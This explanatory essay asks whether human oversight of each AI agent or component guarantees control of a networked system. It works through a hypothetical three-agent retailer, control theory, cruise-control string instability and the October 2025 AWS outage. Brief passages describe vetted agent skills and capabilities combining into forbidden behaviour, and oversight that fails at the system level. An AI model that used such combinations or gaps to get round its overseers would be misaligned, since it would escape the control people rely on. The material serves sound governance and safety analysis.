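# Whether human oversight of individual AI components can guarantee control of a complex networked system

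## What it means to oversee an AI component and to control a network

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor it, review its actions and correct it when it goes wrong. This is a standard safeguard in company policy and in law. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act's drafters had a relatively bounded system in mind. Organisations tend to apply the safeguard one system at a time. They approve a pricing tool or a scheduling program, make someone responsible for it, and assume the whole operation is under control once every system has such a person.

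That last step needs its own argument when the systems act on one another. A *component* is a single AI system, agent or automated controller that people can test, approve and stop separately. A *network* consists of components, people and institutions whose outputs become one another's inputs. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that interactions between agents increasingly shape how such systems behave, more than any single agent does.

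### A retailer with three agents

An agent, as Reid and colleagues use the term, is a large language model with surrounding software that lets it repeatedly plan a step towards its task, act with the tools it has and observe the outcome. In a hypothetical example, an online garden furniture retailer runs three such agents. One sets prices, another orders stock from suppliers, and the third books vans and couriers. Each has an experienced human approver, and nothing takes effect until that person agrees, but no one is responsible for what the three agents do together.

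The retailer's network is the easiest kind to govern. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance, meaning that one organisation governs every agent and can reach all of them without asking anyone's permission. Governance is harder when agents from several firms share a platform, and harder still on the open internet, which has no central authority. Because the retailer has authority over every agent, a lack of authority would not explain a failure to control the whole network.

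Control of any kind depends on a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its later input. A thermostat reads the temperature, determines whether the room is too cold, and switches on the heating if it is, which changes the next reading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls these three functions sensing, decision-making and intervention. Human oversight works the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models it as a loop in which overseers monitor a task, assess the risks against their goals, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effect of their intervention.

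At the retailer, each agent runs a loop, and each approver forms another loop around that agent. A larger loop runs through all three agents, but nobody senses, decides or intervenes at that level. Prices change demand, demand changes orders, orders change stock levels and delivery costs, and stock levels affect the next price.

### Where the person stands

Human involvement is usually classified by its place in the loop. A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop watches the system run and can step in. Others review records of what the system has already done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and lists a weakness for each position: approval becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises, watchers become less vigilant over time, and aggregate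 review handles scale but detects individual harms late. Review after the event is also limited by whether anyone can still undo the damage. The retailer can perhaps cancel yesterday's order to a supplier, but it cannot take back a price that a thousand customers have already paid.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before the agent started, planned jointly with it, monitored it in real time and reviewed the result. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at the authors' company, but the interviews show that a good part of oversight happens before an agent has done anything. Human checks are also frequent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86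 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

None of these positions specifies what the person is watching. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight: one for single outputs in real time, a systemic one for patterns across many tasks, and one for compliance with regulations and contracts. Under their scheme, an organisation could define the task as its entire retail operation and appoint a systemic overseer for it. Our retailer has not appointed one, and putting better people in the other roles would still leave this role vacant.

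### Oversight and control

Regulations often use "oversight" and "control" as if they were the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. They define control as operational: it acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm has to work through control. For example, an alarm that flags unusual orders protects the retailer only if somebody can stop those orders.

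For networks, it is more useful to treat oversight as an activity and control as an ability. Oversight is a person's monitoring, review and correction of a system, whether or not that person can steer it in real time. Control is the ability to set a goal for a system and reliably bring the system to it or keep it there. Manheim and Homewood's division counts an approver in the loop as a control measure because of when the approver acts, whereas under these definitions the approver is overseeing the system, and whether anyone controls it depends on whether it reliably reaches the goal or stays there.

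Manheim and Homewood also give the example most relevant to networks, a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. Management can describe the inspector as separate from the line, overseeing production from outside and removing faulty goods, or it can describe the two as one system with a human in the loop. The machinery is the same in both descriptions, and only the boundary management draws is different. In the retailer's case, the pricing agent and its approver together form a component with a human control built in, but within the whole business the approver is one of six parts, and no one inspects its overall output. Having a human in the loop for pricing therefore doesn't show that anyone oversees the business as a whole. Even for single systems, Manheim and Homewood conclude that a developer who states that a human is in the loop has not yet shown meaningful supervision,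 and must argue the case for the particular risk.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to choose goals that one could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a fair lottery does not control the outcome either, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win.

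They derive four requirements:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change.
- The system serving those goals must have a working control loop.
- The system must have requisite variety, which is roughly a wide enough range of responses for the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of the subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal (vertical alignment) and, where the subsystems overlap, with one another (horizontal alignment).

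In this scheme, two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if pursuing one jeopardises the other, and irrelevant if neither happens. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery company. The company wants parcels to arrive on time at reasonable cost, and the driver's goal of reaching each stop on schedule serves that. The driver's goal of learning the guitar at weekends is irrelevant to the company's. Alignment can also lapse without anyone changing their mind. If a road closes, for example, the company has to replace a delivery target that was sensible before.

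The retailer meets these requirements well for each component but badly for the business as a whole. Each approver has a goal, a loop and some range of responses. The business has a goal, profit, but no loop that serves it, and nobody checks whether low prices, full shelves and fast delivery still help one another when sales jump.

Chin and colleagues express the dependence of control on goals as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that reliably achieves it. Someone is in control of *g* if a system *s* is available for which the answer is yes. They add that one can be in control of *g* and not of another goal *h*, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g* or the reverse. Suppose the answer is yes for competitive prices with the pricing agent, for full shelves with the purchasing agent and for prompt delivery with the delivery agent. These answers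 do not imply a yes for annual profit with all three agents running together, which has to be established separately. Nor is control of every part always necessary for control of the whole, since a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

Chin and colleagues discuss an objection from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system and never command it. If so, no one could control a business or an economy. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec recommend, observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, is close to their own idea of control. That seems right, and the dispute is largely about words. A more practical difficulty is that their definition lets the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". For example, a retailer whose owners accept a profit in three years out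 of four can be in control of its goal, while a rival with identical agents and stricter owners is not.

### What the approver can change

Two people who both count as "in the loop" may have very different powers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference using oracle machines from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source, in this case the person, and continue with the answer. The classification depends on how many *real* queries the program makes, meaning queries whose possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count as a real query.

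| Design | What the person can do | Formal counterpart | Route planner | The retailer's pricing approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process finish or stop it | Total function (the output does not depend on the person) | Accept or reject one route | Accept or reject one price list |
| Endpoint action | Give the final answer | Many-one reduction (one real query, whose answer is the output) | Choose among several routes | Choose among three price lists |
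| Involved interaction | Answer repeated questions that redirect the work | Turing reduction (more than one real query, possibly without a fixed limit) | Discuss when and why to travel, and perhaps end up on a train | Work through season, stock and rivals' prices before any list exists |

Much of what organisations call approval falls in the top row. A person who can only accept or reject a finished proposal is in the loop by the ordinary definition but contributes nothing to the content of the decision. Chiodo and colleagues place the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 in this category. The driver could brake or take the wheel but could not correct the software, which kept misclassifying the person crossing the road.

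They favour involved interaction, since every real query exposes an intermediate step to human judgement. They concede that the more the person and the machine pass work back and forth, the harder it becomes to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a failure. They also note that formally similar designs can differ a good deal in use. For example, a person could answer twenty yes-or-no questions but could not choose from a list of about a million options, though both carry the same amount of information.

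Their formalism covers one decision process at a time, but one of its details also applies to networks. Suppose a program computes a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even rules out no value of *n*, but then learning whether *k* is even settles whether *n* is even. Whether a question makes a difference therefore depends on the whole computation, not just on the question. Now let *n* be the retailer's profit. The pricing approver may make a real choice about prices and the purchasing approver a real choice about orders, but neither choice alone settles whether the business makes money. Moving every approver to the bottom row of the table would give each of them more influence over their own agent, but none of them would be answering a question about the overall profit.

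### What a guarantee demands

The claim that component oversight guarantees control means that the network reaches its goal or stays there whenever people properly oversee each component. One possible case in which people properly oversee every component and still lose control of the network is enough to disprove the claim, even if it has not happened yet.

The test is too easy to fail unless "properly" is read strictly. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer understands the system well enough, has the self-control to act on their own judgement, has the power to intervene, and has intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. An approver who is asleep or powerless doesn't meet these conditions and so isn't a counterexample. Guaranteeing that a stop button exists isn't enough either. The World Economic Forum's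 *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that regulation can guarantee the possibility of intervention, but not that the person can still tell whether intervention is warranted.

In an invented counterexample, a retailer sells a garden chair for £100 that costs £70 to buy and £15 to deliver, for a profit of £15. The pricing approver allows discounts of up to £8. The purchasing approver allows up to £5 extra per chair for a rush order, and the delivery approver allows up to £5 extra for an express courier. Any one of these concessions leaves a profit. But a discount raises demand, which makes a rush order necessary, and the extra volume exceeds what the vans can carry, so couriers are needed too. The retailer now receives £92 for a chair that costs £75 to buy and £20 to deliver, and loses £3 on every sale. This happens even though all three approvers understood their agents, could refuse,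 and kept to sensible limits.

The retailer could have prevented this loss by setting tighter limits that totalled less than £15, but someone would have had to add them up, and nobody was responsible for doing that.

One can also fairly object that a literal guarantee is too much to ask. Chin and colleagues argue that no one ever has absolute control, since loops fail and no system can respond to every disturbance. The question would be trivial if a flood at the warehouse counted as a counterexample. The failures worth studying, such as the loss on the chairs, arise from the interaction between components under ordinary conditions, while every component works as its approver intended.

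The weaker question is whether component oversight makes control *likely*. This could mean that a network is better off with overseers than without them, or that control is likely enough to rely on. Gaube and colleagues use the first standard, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The retailer's approvers would probably meet it, if only because they would catch a chair priced at £1 instead of £100. Whether oversight meets the second, more demanding standard depends on how often individually acceptable actions combine badly, which an approver's success rate at catching bad price lists doesn't measure.

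Most existing measurements are of individual components. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports one from a study called READY, in which two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same 76% reliability. So accuracy is a poor guide to how much oversight even a single system will need. A comparable figure for the retailer would have to be based on profitable weeks instead of correct price lists.

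## How safe and stable parts can form an unsafe or unstable whole

The retailer lost £3 on each garden chair because three concessions added up. The loss would still have been £3 a chair a month later, because nothing fed back to increase it. But when components react to one another's reactions, a deviation can keep growing even if each component would return to normal on its own. The simplest example of this can be described with two equations.

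### Two stable components

*Stability* is the tendency of a system to return to its normal state after a small disturbance. Suppose the retailer's pricing agent deepens its discounts when the warehouse is too full. The purchasing agent mistakes the extra sales for lasting demand and orders more than the discounts clear. Let *x*₁ be the amount by which discounts exceed their normal level and *x*₂ the amount by which stock exceeds its normal level. A simple model of the pair is:

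*x*₁′ = −*x*₁ + *k*·*x*₂

*x*₂′ = −*x*₂ + *k*·*x*₁

The prime marks a rate of change. In the first equation, −*x*₁ pulls discounts back towards normal, and *k*·*x*₂ pushes them up when stock is high. The number *k* measures how strongly each agent reacts to the other.

An approver who tests the pricing agent alone keeps stock at its normal level, so *x*₂ is zero. The first equation becomes *x*₁′ = −*x*₁, and any excess discount shrinks by about 63% in each unit of time. The purchasing agent passes the same test. But *k* has dropped out of the equation, so the test gives the same result whether an agent reacts weakly or strongly to the other.

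Adding the two equations shows that the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ changes at a rate of −1 + *k* times its own value. Subtracting them shows that the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ changes at a rate of −1 − *k* times its own value. These two factors are the eigenvalues of the combined system. The sum or difference shrinks toward zero if its eigenvalue is negative and grows if its eigenvalue is positive.

At *k* = 0.5 the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so the pair returns to normal, though more slowly than either agent would alone. At *k* = 2 they are 1 and −3, so discounts and stock drive each other upwards. If discounts start one unit too deep and stock starts at its normal level, the excess discount after three units of time is about 0.12 at *k* = 0.5 and about 10 at *k* = 2.

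The equations hold only for small disturbances. In a real business the growth would stop at some point, because the warehouse would fill up or an approver's cap on discounts would take effect. But two agents held at these limits have not returned to their normal state, and nobody is keeping the business at its goal.

### The small-gain theorem

The *gain* of a component is the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance. If stock stays one unit too high, discounts settle *k* units too deep, so the pricing agent has a gain of *k*. The purchasing agent also has a gain of *k*. A disturbance is therefore multiplied by *k*² each time it goes round the loop, and it shrinks with every round if *k*² is less than one.

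George Zames proved the general version, the small-gain theorem, in 1966. Two components that are stable on their own, with gains γ₁ and γ₂, form a stable loop if γ₁γ₂ < 1. Each gain is the largest factor by which the component can multiply the size of any disturbance, fast or slow. At *k* = 0.5 the product is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees stability. At *k* = 2 the product is 4, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the loop is stable.

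A product above one does not prove that the loop is unstable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not generally necessary. Suppose the purchasing agent instead cuts its orders when discounts deepen, so that the second equation becomes *x*₂′ = −*x*₂ − *k*·*x*₁. The gains are unchanged, and their product at *k* = 2 is still 4, but the eigenvalues are now −1 ± 2*i*. The imaginary part makes discounts and stock swing up and down, and the negative real part makes the swings die away. This pair is stable for every value of *k*. The theorem uses only the size of a disturbance, so it misses cases in which the disturbance comes back reversed and cancels itself. *A networked small-gain theorem based on discrete-time diagonal stability* (2024) gives another example, in which the small-gain condition requires γ₁ + γ₂ < 1 but a finer test also accepts some larger gains.

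Whether a pair of agents is stable depends on the product of their gains. A pricing agent with a gain of 1.5 is harmless next to a purchasing agent with a gain of 0.5, since the product is 0.75. Next to one with a gain of 0.8, the product is 1.2, and in the original model the pair runs away. The pricing agent is the same in both cases, so its approver could not tell which situation the business is in by studying that agent further.

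Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the small-gain theorem to any number of components. They assume that each component is input-to-state stable, meaning that a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation and the component returns to normal once the disturbance stops. They arrange the gains in a matrix whose entries describe how strongly each component influences each of the others. If every gain is a fixed factor, the network is stable when the matrix's spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per pass after many passes through the network. If the gains vary with the size of the disturbance, the network is stable when every combination of disturbances comes back from one pass smaller in at least one component, by some margin. *Small gain theorems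 for large scale systems* (2009) applies such a condition to a neural network whose subsystems are all input-to-state stable, which does not by itself guarantee that the whole network is.

Checking components in pairs is not enough either. Suppose the retailer's delivery agent joins the loop, and each of the three agents pushes the other two upwards with a gain of 0.6. Any two pass the test, because the product of their gains is 0.36. The spectral radius for all three is 1.2, and the extended model does run away, with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The retailer could therefore lose stability by adding a third agent, even though every agent and every pair had passed its test.

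These calculations need a known *k*. Language-model agents follow no equation this simple, so researchers have to look for comparable effects by experiment.

### Amplification along a chain

Dashkovskiy and colleagues also cite the result that a cascade, in which influence runs in only one direction, is input-to-state stable if each of its components is. This rules out runaway growth, but a disturbance can still become large as it passes through the cascade. If every component passes on 1.1 times the disturbance it receives, each component's overseer sees an increase of only 10%, but the disturbance is 6.7 times larger after 20 components.

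A line of cars with adaptive cruise control can be unstable even when each car is stable on its own. The system holds a chosen speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the one in front, so a disturbance travels backwards from car to car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) defines a car as *locally stable* if it returns to the right distance behind a leader driving at constant speed, and a line of cars as *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. In one simple model, where the car adjusts its speed only to the gap ahead, any positive time gap *T* and adjustment time *τ* give local stability, but string stability requires *T* to be at least twice *τ*. A car with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and an adjustment time of one second is therefore locally stable, but a line of such cars is not string stable.

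In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which a test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car driven at set speeds. They then fitted an equation to each model's behaviour and used it to calculate whether a line of identical cars would be string unstable, meaning that it would amplify a disturbance. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could select.

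For one model they also ran the test on the road, with seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph. Once the cars were driving steadily, the lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. On average, each car's drop in speed was about 1.23 times that of the car ahead. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The fitted equation had predicted a drop of only 21 mph. They judged the other six models from their fitted equations alone.

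Every car in the line had a human driver who could brake, and every cruise control system kept its car behind the one ahead. The arrangement resembles the retailer's, with one person per component and nobody in charge of the whole. Component tests can still be useful. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) points out that testing one pair of cars is enough to determine the string stability of a whole line if all the cars behave identically. The tester has to check whether the follower slows by more than the leader, as well as whether it settles down afterwards. The result can also depend on the disturbance. The paper's test car, a 2015 electric model, was string unstable, yet lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances, because a car is string unstable if it amplifies speed changes at even one frequency.

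Newer tests have also mostly found commercial systems to be string unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues review several, including a 2021 trial of ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground. They attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. This is better for the person inside each car but worse for the cars behind. One analysis in their review found that longer time gaps promoted string stability, but the seven models of 2018 remained unstable even at their longest setting, although disturbances usually grew more slowly at that setting. Some designs are string stable, including some in which the cars exchange data.

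Electric cars may behave better than combustion cars. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared ten cars of each type following another vehicle under adaptive cruise control. The median of the cars' average deviations from cruising speed was 0.393 metres per second for electric cars and 0.663 for combustion cars. However, the researchers analysed each line of cars in pairs and did not measure whether disturbances grew along the line.

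The evidence that commercial cruise control amplifies disturbances is much stronger than the evidence that human drivers don't. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report an experiment in Hefei, China, in which 25 human-driven cars damped small disturbances and no traffic wave formed. They suggest that drivers leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed, so a follower can absorb a slight slowdown without braking sharply. When they simulated the same line under cruise control, using the equations that Gunter and colleagues had fitted, six bands of slow traffic appeared. However, this compares real people with simulated machines. People also cause traffic waves, as in a 2008 experiment cited by Korbmacher and colleagues, where 22 human-driven cars on a circular track produced a jam with no obstacle.

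### Capabilities that combine

A network can also become unsafe without any quantity growing, when its components together can do something forbidden that none of them could do alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes agents by their capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database. Rules specify which capabilities together produce another one. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything that results from applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

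Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. The proof is a counterexample with three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden. Under the only rule, *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. One agent has only *u*₁ and the other has only *u*₂. Neither can reach *f* alone, so both are safe, but they reach it once they pool their capabilities.

At the retailer, suppose *u*₁ is reading customer records, *u*₂ is sending messages outside the company, and the forbidden capability is passing customer records to outsiders. Neither agent can do this alone, because each lacks the other's capability. Each approver would therefore be right to pass their own agent, but the combination is dangerous if, and only if, the agents can exchange data.

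The counterexample depends on a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had just one, anything the pair could reach would already be reachable by at least one of the agents alone. Spera examined 900 records of tasks that require several tools, from two public benchmarks, to find out how common such joint dependencies are. At least one appeared in 42.6% of the records overall, 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other.

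The 42.6% figure counts tasks with joint dependencies, whether or not anything went wrong. Most of these dependencies are an ordinary part of useful work. In Spera's example of booking a trip, an agent can find the best combined price only once it has the traveller's profile, the flights and the hotels. For the benchmark with the higher share, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the records by hand.

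Spera also concedes that the underlying result is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and computer scientists have long known of it, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine limited permissions into greater ones. Spera presents the contribution as a precise version of the result for AI agents. Another theorem in the paper is wrong. It states that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ alone adds one capability and so does *u*₂, but together they add three. The main proof does not rely on this theorem, so it still stands.

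Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem holds only when designers do not know which other components theirs will join. If the retailer looks at the whole network, it can remove either capability or keep the two agents apart. Spera proposes a check of this kind, which lists the smallest unsafe combinations in advance and compares them with the agents' pooled capabilities. The check can find only combinations that follow from its list of rules, so somebody must already have realised that *u*₁ and *u*₂ produce *f*.

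*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that, in practice, add-on skills for AI agents that each pass security vetting can combine to produce harmful behaviour. The researchers searched for harmful combinations, so their result shows that such combinations exist, but not how often users would come across one by accident.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. The disruption to AWS services there lasted more than 14 hours. The systems involved were conventional automation, not AI, but they were separate components acting on one another.

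The fault began in the system that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates a service's name into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up plans for directing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently of one another, so that the system can survive the loss of one copy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

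1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time the delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one at the service's main regional address.
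4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. All the network addresses for that entry disappeared, and the system was left in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Engineers had to restore the entry by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

AWS describes the cause both as a "latent defect" and as an "unlikely interaction between two of the DNS Enactors", and there is a case for each. The failure required a second Enactor to apply a newer plan between the first one's check and its update, so the copies that AWS added for resilience made it possible. But changing one program would also have prevented it, because an Enactor that repeated its check at the moment of each update would not have installed the old plan.

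The first stage was therefore an interaction failure that a defect in one component's design made possible. It is not a clear counterexample to the claim that component oversight guarantees control, because the check failed at its only purpose. A reviewer who tested one Enactor at a time would have found nothing wrong, but could have rejected the design after asking what other copies might do in the meantime.

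Interactions between components played a larger part in the later stages of the outage. AWS's virtual servers run on physical machines, and each machine needs a current lease from a management system before it can accept new work. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all, but the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, which added to the load. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Its engineers had no established procedure for it and eventually restored the system by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of it.

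A backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. An automatic health checker tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, and the tests failed even where the equipment was sound. The checker removed that equipment from service and put it back when the next test succeeded. This switching increased the checker's load, which delayed further checks and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

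This stage comes closest to a failure caused purely by the interaction between parts, although conditions were no longer ordinary by then. The checker followed the sensible rule of removing equipment that fails a test. But the test results were misleading because another system was running late, and acting on them made later results worse. At 9:36 engineers broke the loop by switching off the automatic failover. Someone responsible for the failover alone would have had little reason to do that, since the failover was responding to failed checks as its designers intended.

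## When control of the parts is enough

The retailer's pricing and purchasing agents went out of control together at *k* = 2 but settled at *k* = 0.5, with the same approvers both times. In some networks, managing each part separately is enough to keep the whole under control, either because the parts disturb one another very little or because the local controllers are very well placed.

### Weakly connected parts

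The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of such networks in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in any one room are about equally warm after several hours, while the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

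In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, it depends only on the overall temperature of each of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Someone in charge of a single room could ignore the rest for hours at a time, and after that would need only one temperature reading from each.

The retailer's equations behave in the same way when *k* is small. At *k* = 0.05 the eigenvalues are −0.95 and −1.05, so the pair returns to normal almost as fast as either agent would alone, and an approver who tests one agent in isolation misjudges the speed of recovery by about 5%. But the coupling is weak only relative to each agent's own tendency to return to normal. Without the terms −*x*₁ and −*x*₂, which provide that tendency, the same *k* would make a deviation double about every 14 units of time.

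Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of those one could imagine, but he thought they were common in nature and in organisations, where most people deal with one superior and a few subordinates. He gave examples but no measurements. He also named an exception, consumption in an economy, which is strongly linked to most of the other parts. The retailer has the same exception on a small scale, because its three agents exchange few messages but all act on the same customers.

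Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) finds Simon's account of social systems incomplete compared with later research on complex adaptive systems. Both criticisms concern how many systems are nearly decomposable, not whether separate management works for those that are.

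### Local controllers and fixed modes

Local control can also work when the coupling is strong, provided the right controllers have the right information. Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*, found exactly when local controllers can stabilise a linear system whose equations do not change over time. The system has several control stations, each of which sees only some of the measurements and sets only some of the inputs. A *mode* is a pattern of behaviour that grows or decays at its own rate, given by its eigenvalue. A *fixed mode* is one that no local feedback can alter. Local controllers can stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode decays without help.

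A system with one variable is enough to show how a fixed mode arises:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

If nobody acts, *u* is zero and *x* grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. Suppose station A sets *u* but cannot see *x*, while station B sees *x* but cannot set anything. A can then only follow a schedule written in advance. Such a schedule works for only one starting value, because any error in that value grows 20-fold in three units of time. B can choose any rule for responding to *x*, but has no way to carry it out. The growth rate of 1 is therefore an unstable fixed mode.

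Now let B report *x* to A. A can then set *u* = −2*x*, which turns the equation into *x*′ = −*x*, so the deviation dies away. This one line of communication solves the problem. Neither station was faulty, and a central controller with both stations' powers could have done the task easily. *Selection of overlapping interaction through approximate decentralized fixed mode measure* (2019) notes that a system can be fully controllable and observable from the centre and still have decentralised fixed modes. At the retailer, the delivery approver may see late parcels pile up while only the pricing approver can slow the sales that cause them. Putting a better approver in either post would not help.

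Wang and Davison's paper proved only the first steps of its two main results. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) supplied the full proof and extended it to any rule about which controller may see which measurement. It confirmed that linear controllers with memory still cannot move a fixed mode, but can bring all the other modes arbitrarily close to any chosen rates. For a known linear system, an engineer can therefore work out which controllers need which measurements before anyone builds a controller.

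The theorem assumes that controllers can apply inputs of any size. *Decentralized control with input saturation*, by Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti, shows that when inputs have a maximum size, recovery from large disturbances also requires that the uncontrolled system have no exponentially growing mode. In the example, if *u* must stay between −1 and 1, then once *x* exceeds 1, even a central controller with perfect information cannot stop it from rising.

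### Components that their own controllers can stabilise

*On the decentralized control of interconnected dynamical systems* (Saeks, 1979) gives the result most favourable to component oversight. For the class of networks Saeks studied, the fixed modes are exactly the uncontrollable and unobservable states of the individual components. Local controllers can therefore stabilise the network if and only if each component can be stabilised. Saeks also showed that a single global controller would need the same conditions, so it could not stabilise any such network that well-chosen local controllers could not.

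Saeks's theorem is consistent with the runaway pair, whose agents were both stable alone, because it is about what local controllers *could* achieve. If each approver adds a correction of −*c* times their own agent's deviation, the eigenvalues become −1 − *c* + *k* and −1 − *c* − *k*. At *k* = 2, setting *c* = 1.5 gives −0.5 and −4.5, so the pair is stable even though neither approver looks at the other's agent.

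Choosing *c* is difficult. It has to be greater than *k* − 1, but an approver who tests an agent in isolation finds it already stable and has no reason to add any correction. So someone has to know *k*, or at least an upper limit for it. A cautious retailer could set *c* = 5, which is enough for any *k* below 6, and then leave the approvers to work separately. But the agents would then respond less to excess stock. At *k* = 2, discounts would settle only a third of a unit deeper for each unit of excess stock, instead of two units deeper, and clearing excess stock is presumably one reason for having a pricing agent.

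Saeks's result also has conditions. Ramakrishna and Viswanadham (1982), in *Decentralized Control of Interconnected Dynamical Systems*, list it among the results for constant interconnections, in which each component passes its output on immediately and in fixed proportions. They studied connections with their own dynamics, as in some heat exchangers. A backlog of undelivered chairs is such a connection, because it links purchasing to delivery and its size depends on past orders and deliveries. It may not belong to any approver's component. Their conditions for local stabilisation include stable connections and mild restrictions on the components. In their model, a neighbour's influence also enters a component through the same input as the local controller's signal, so the controller is in a position to counteract it. Research on the fixed modes of interconnected systems continued with Özgüner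 and Davison (1983), in *Characterizations of decentralized fixed modes for interconnected systems*.

Saeks's result does not cover the two-station example, because neither station can stabilise the process by itself. Poorly drawn component boundaries can create the same problem. If one team owns the dashboard and another owns the controls, each may be in charge of a "component" that nobody can stabilise.

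More recent work turns such results into tests of individual subsystems. *A Decentralized Analysis and Control Synthesis Approach for Networked Systems* (2022) gives theorems showing that a network is stable if every subsystem passes its own test. Any such test must account for the links between subsystems.

### Steering a network through a few nodes

A controller may not need to reach every component. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how few nodes a controller must drive directly to steer a whole network. They call a network controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. *Driver nodes* are the nodes that need separate signals for this.

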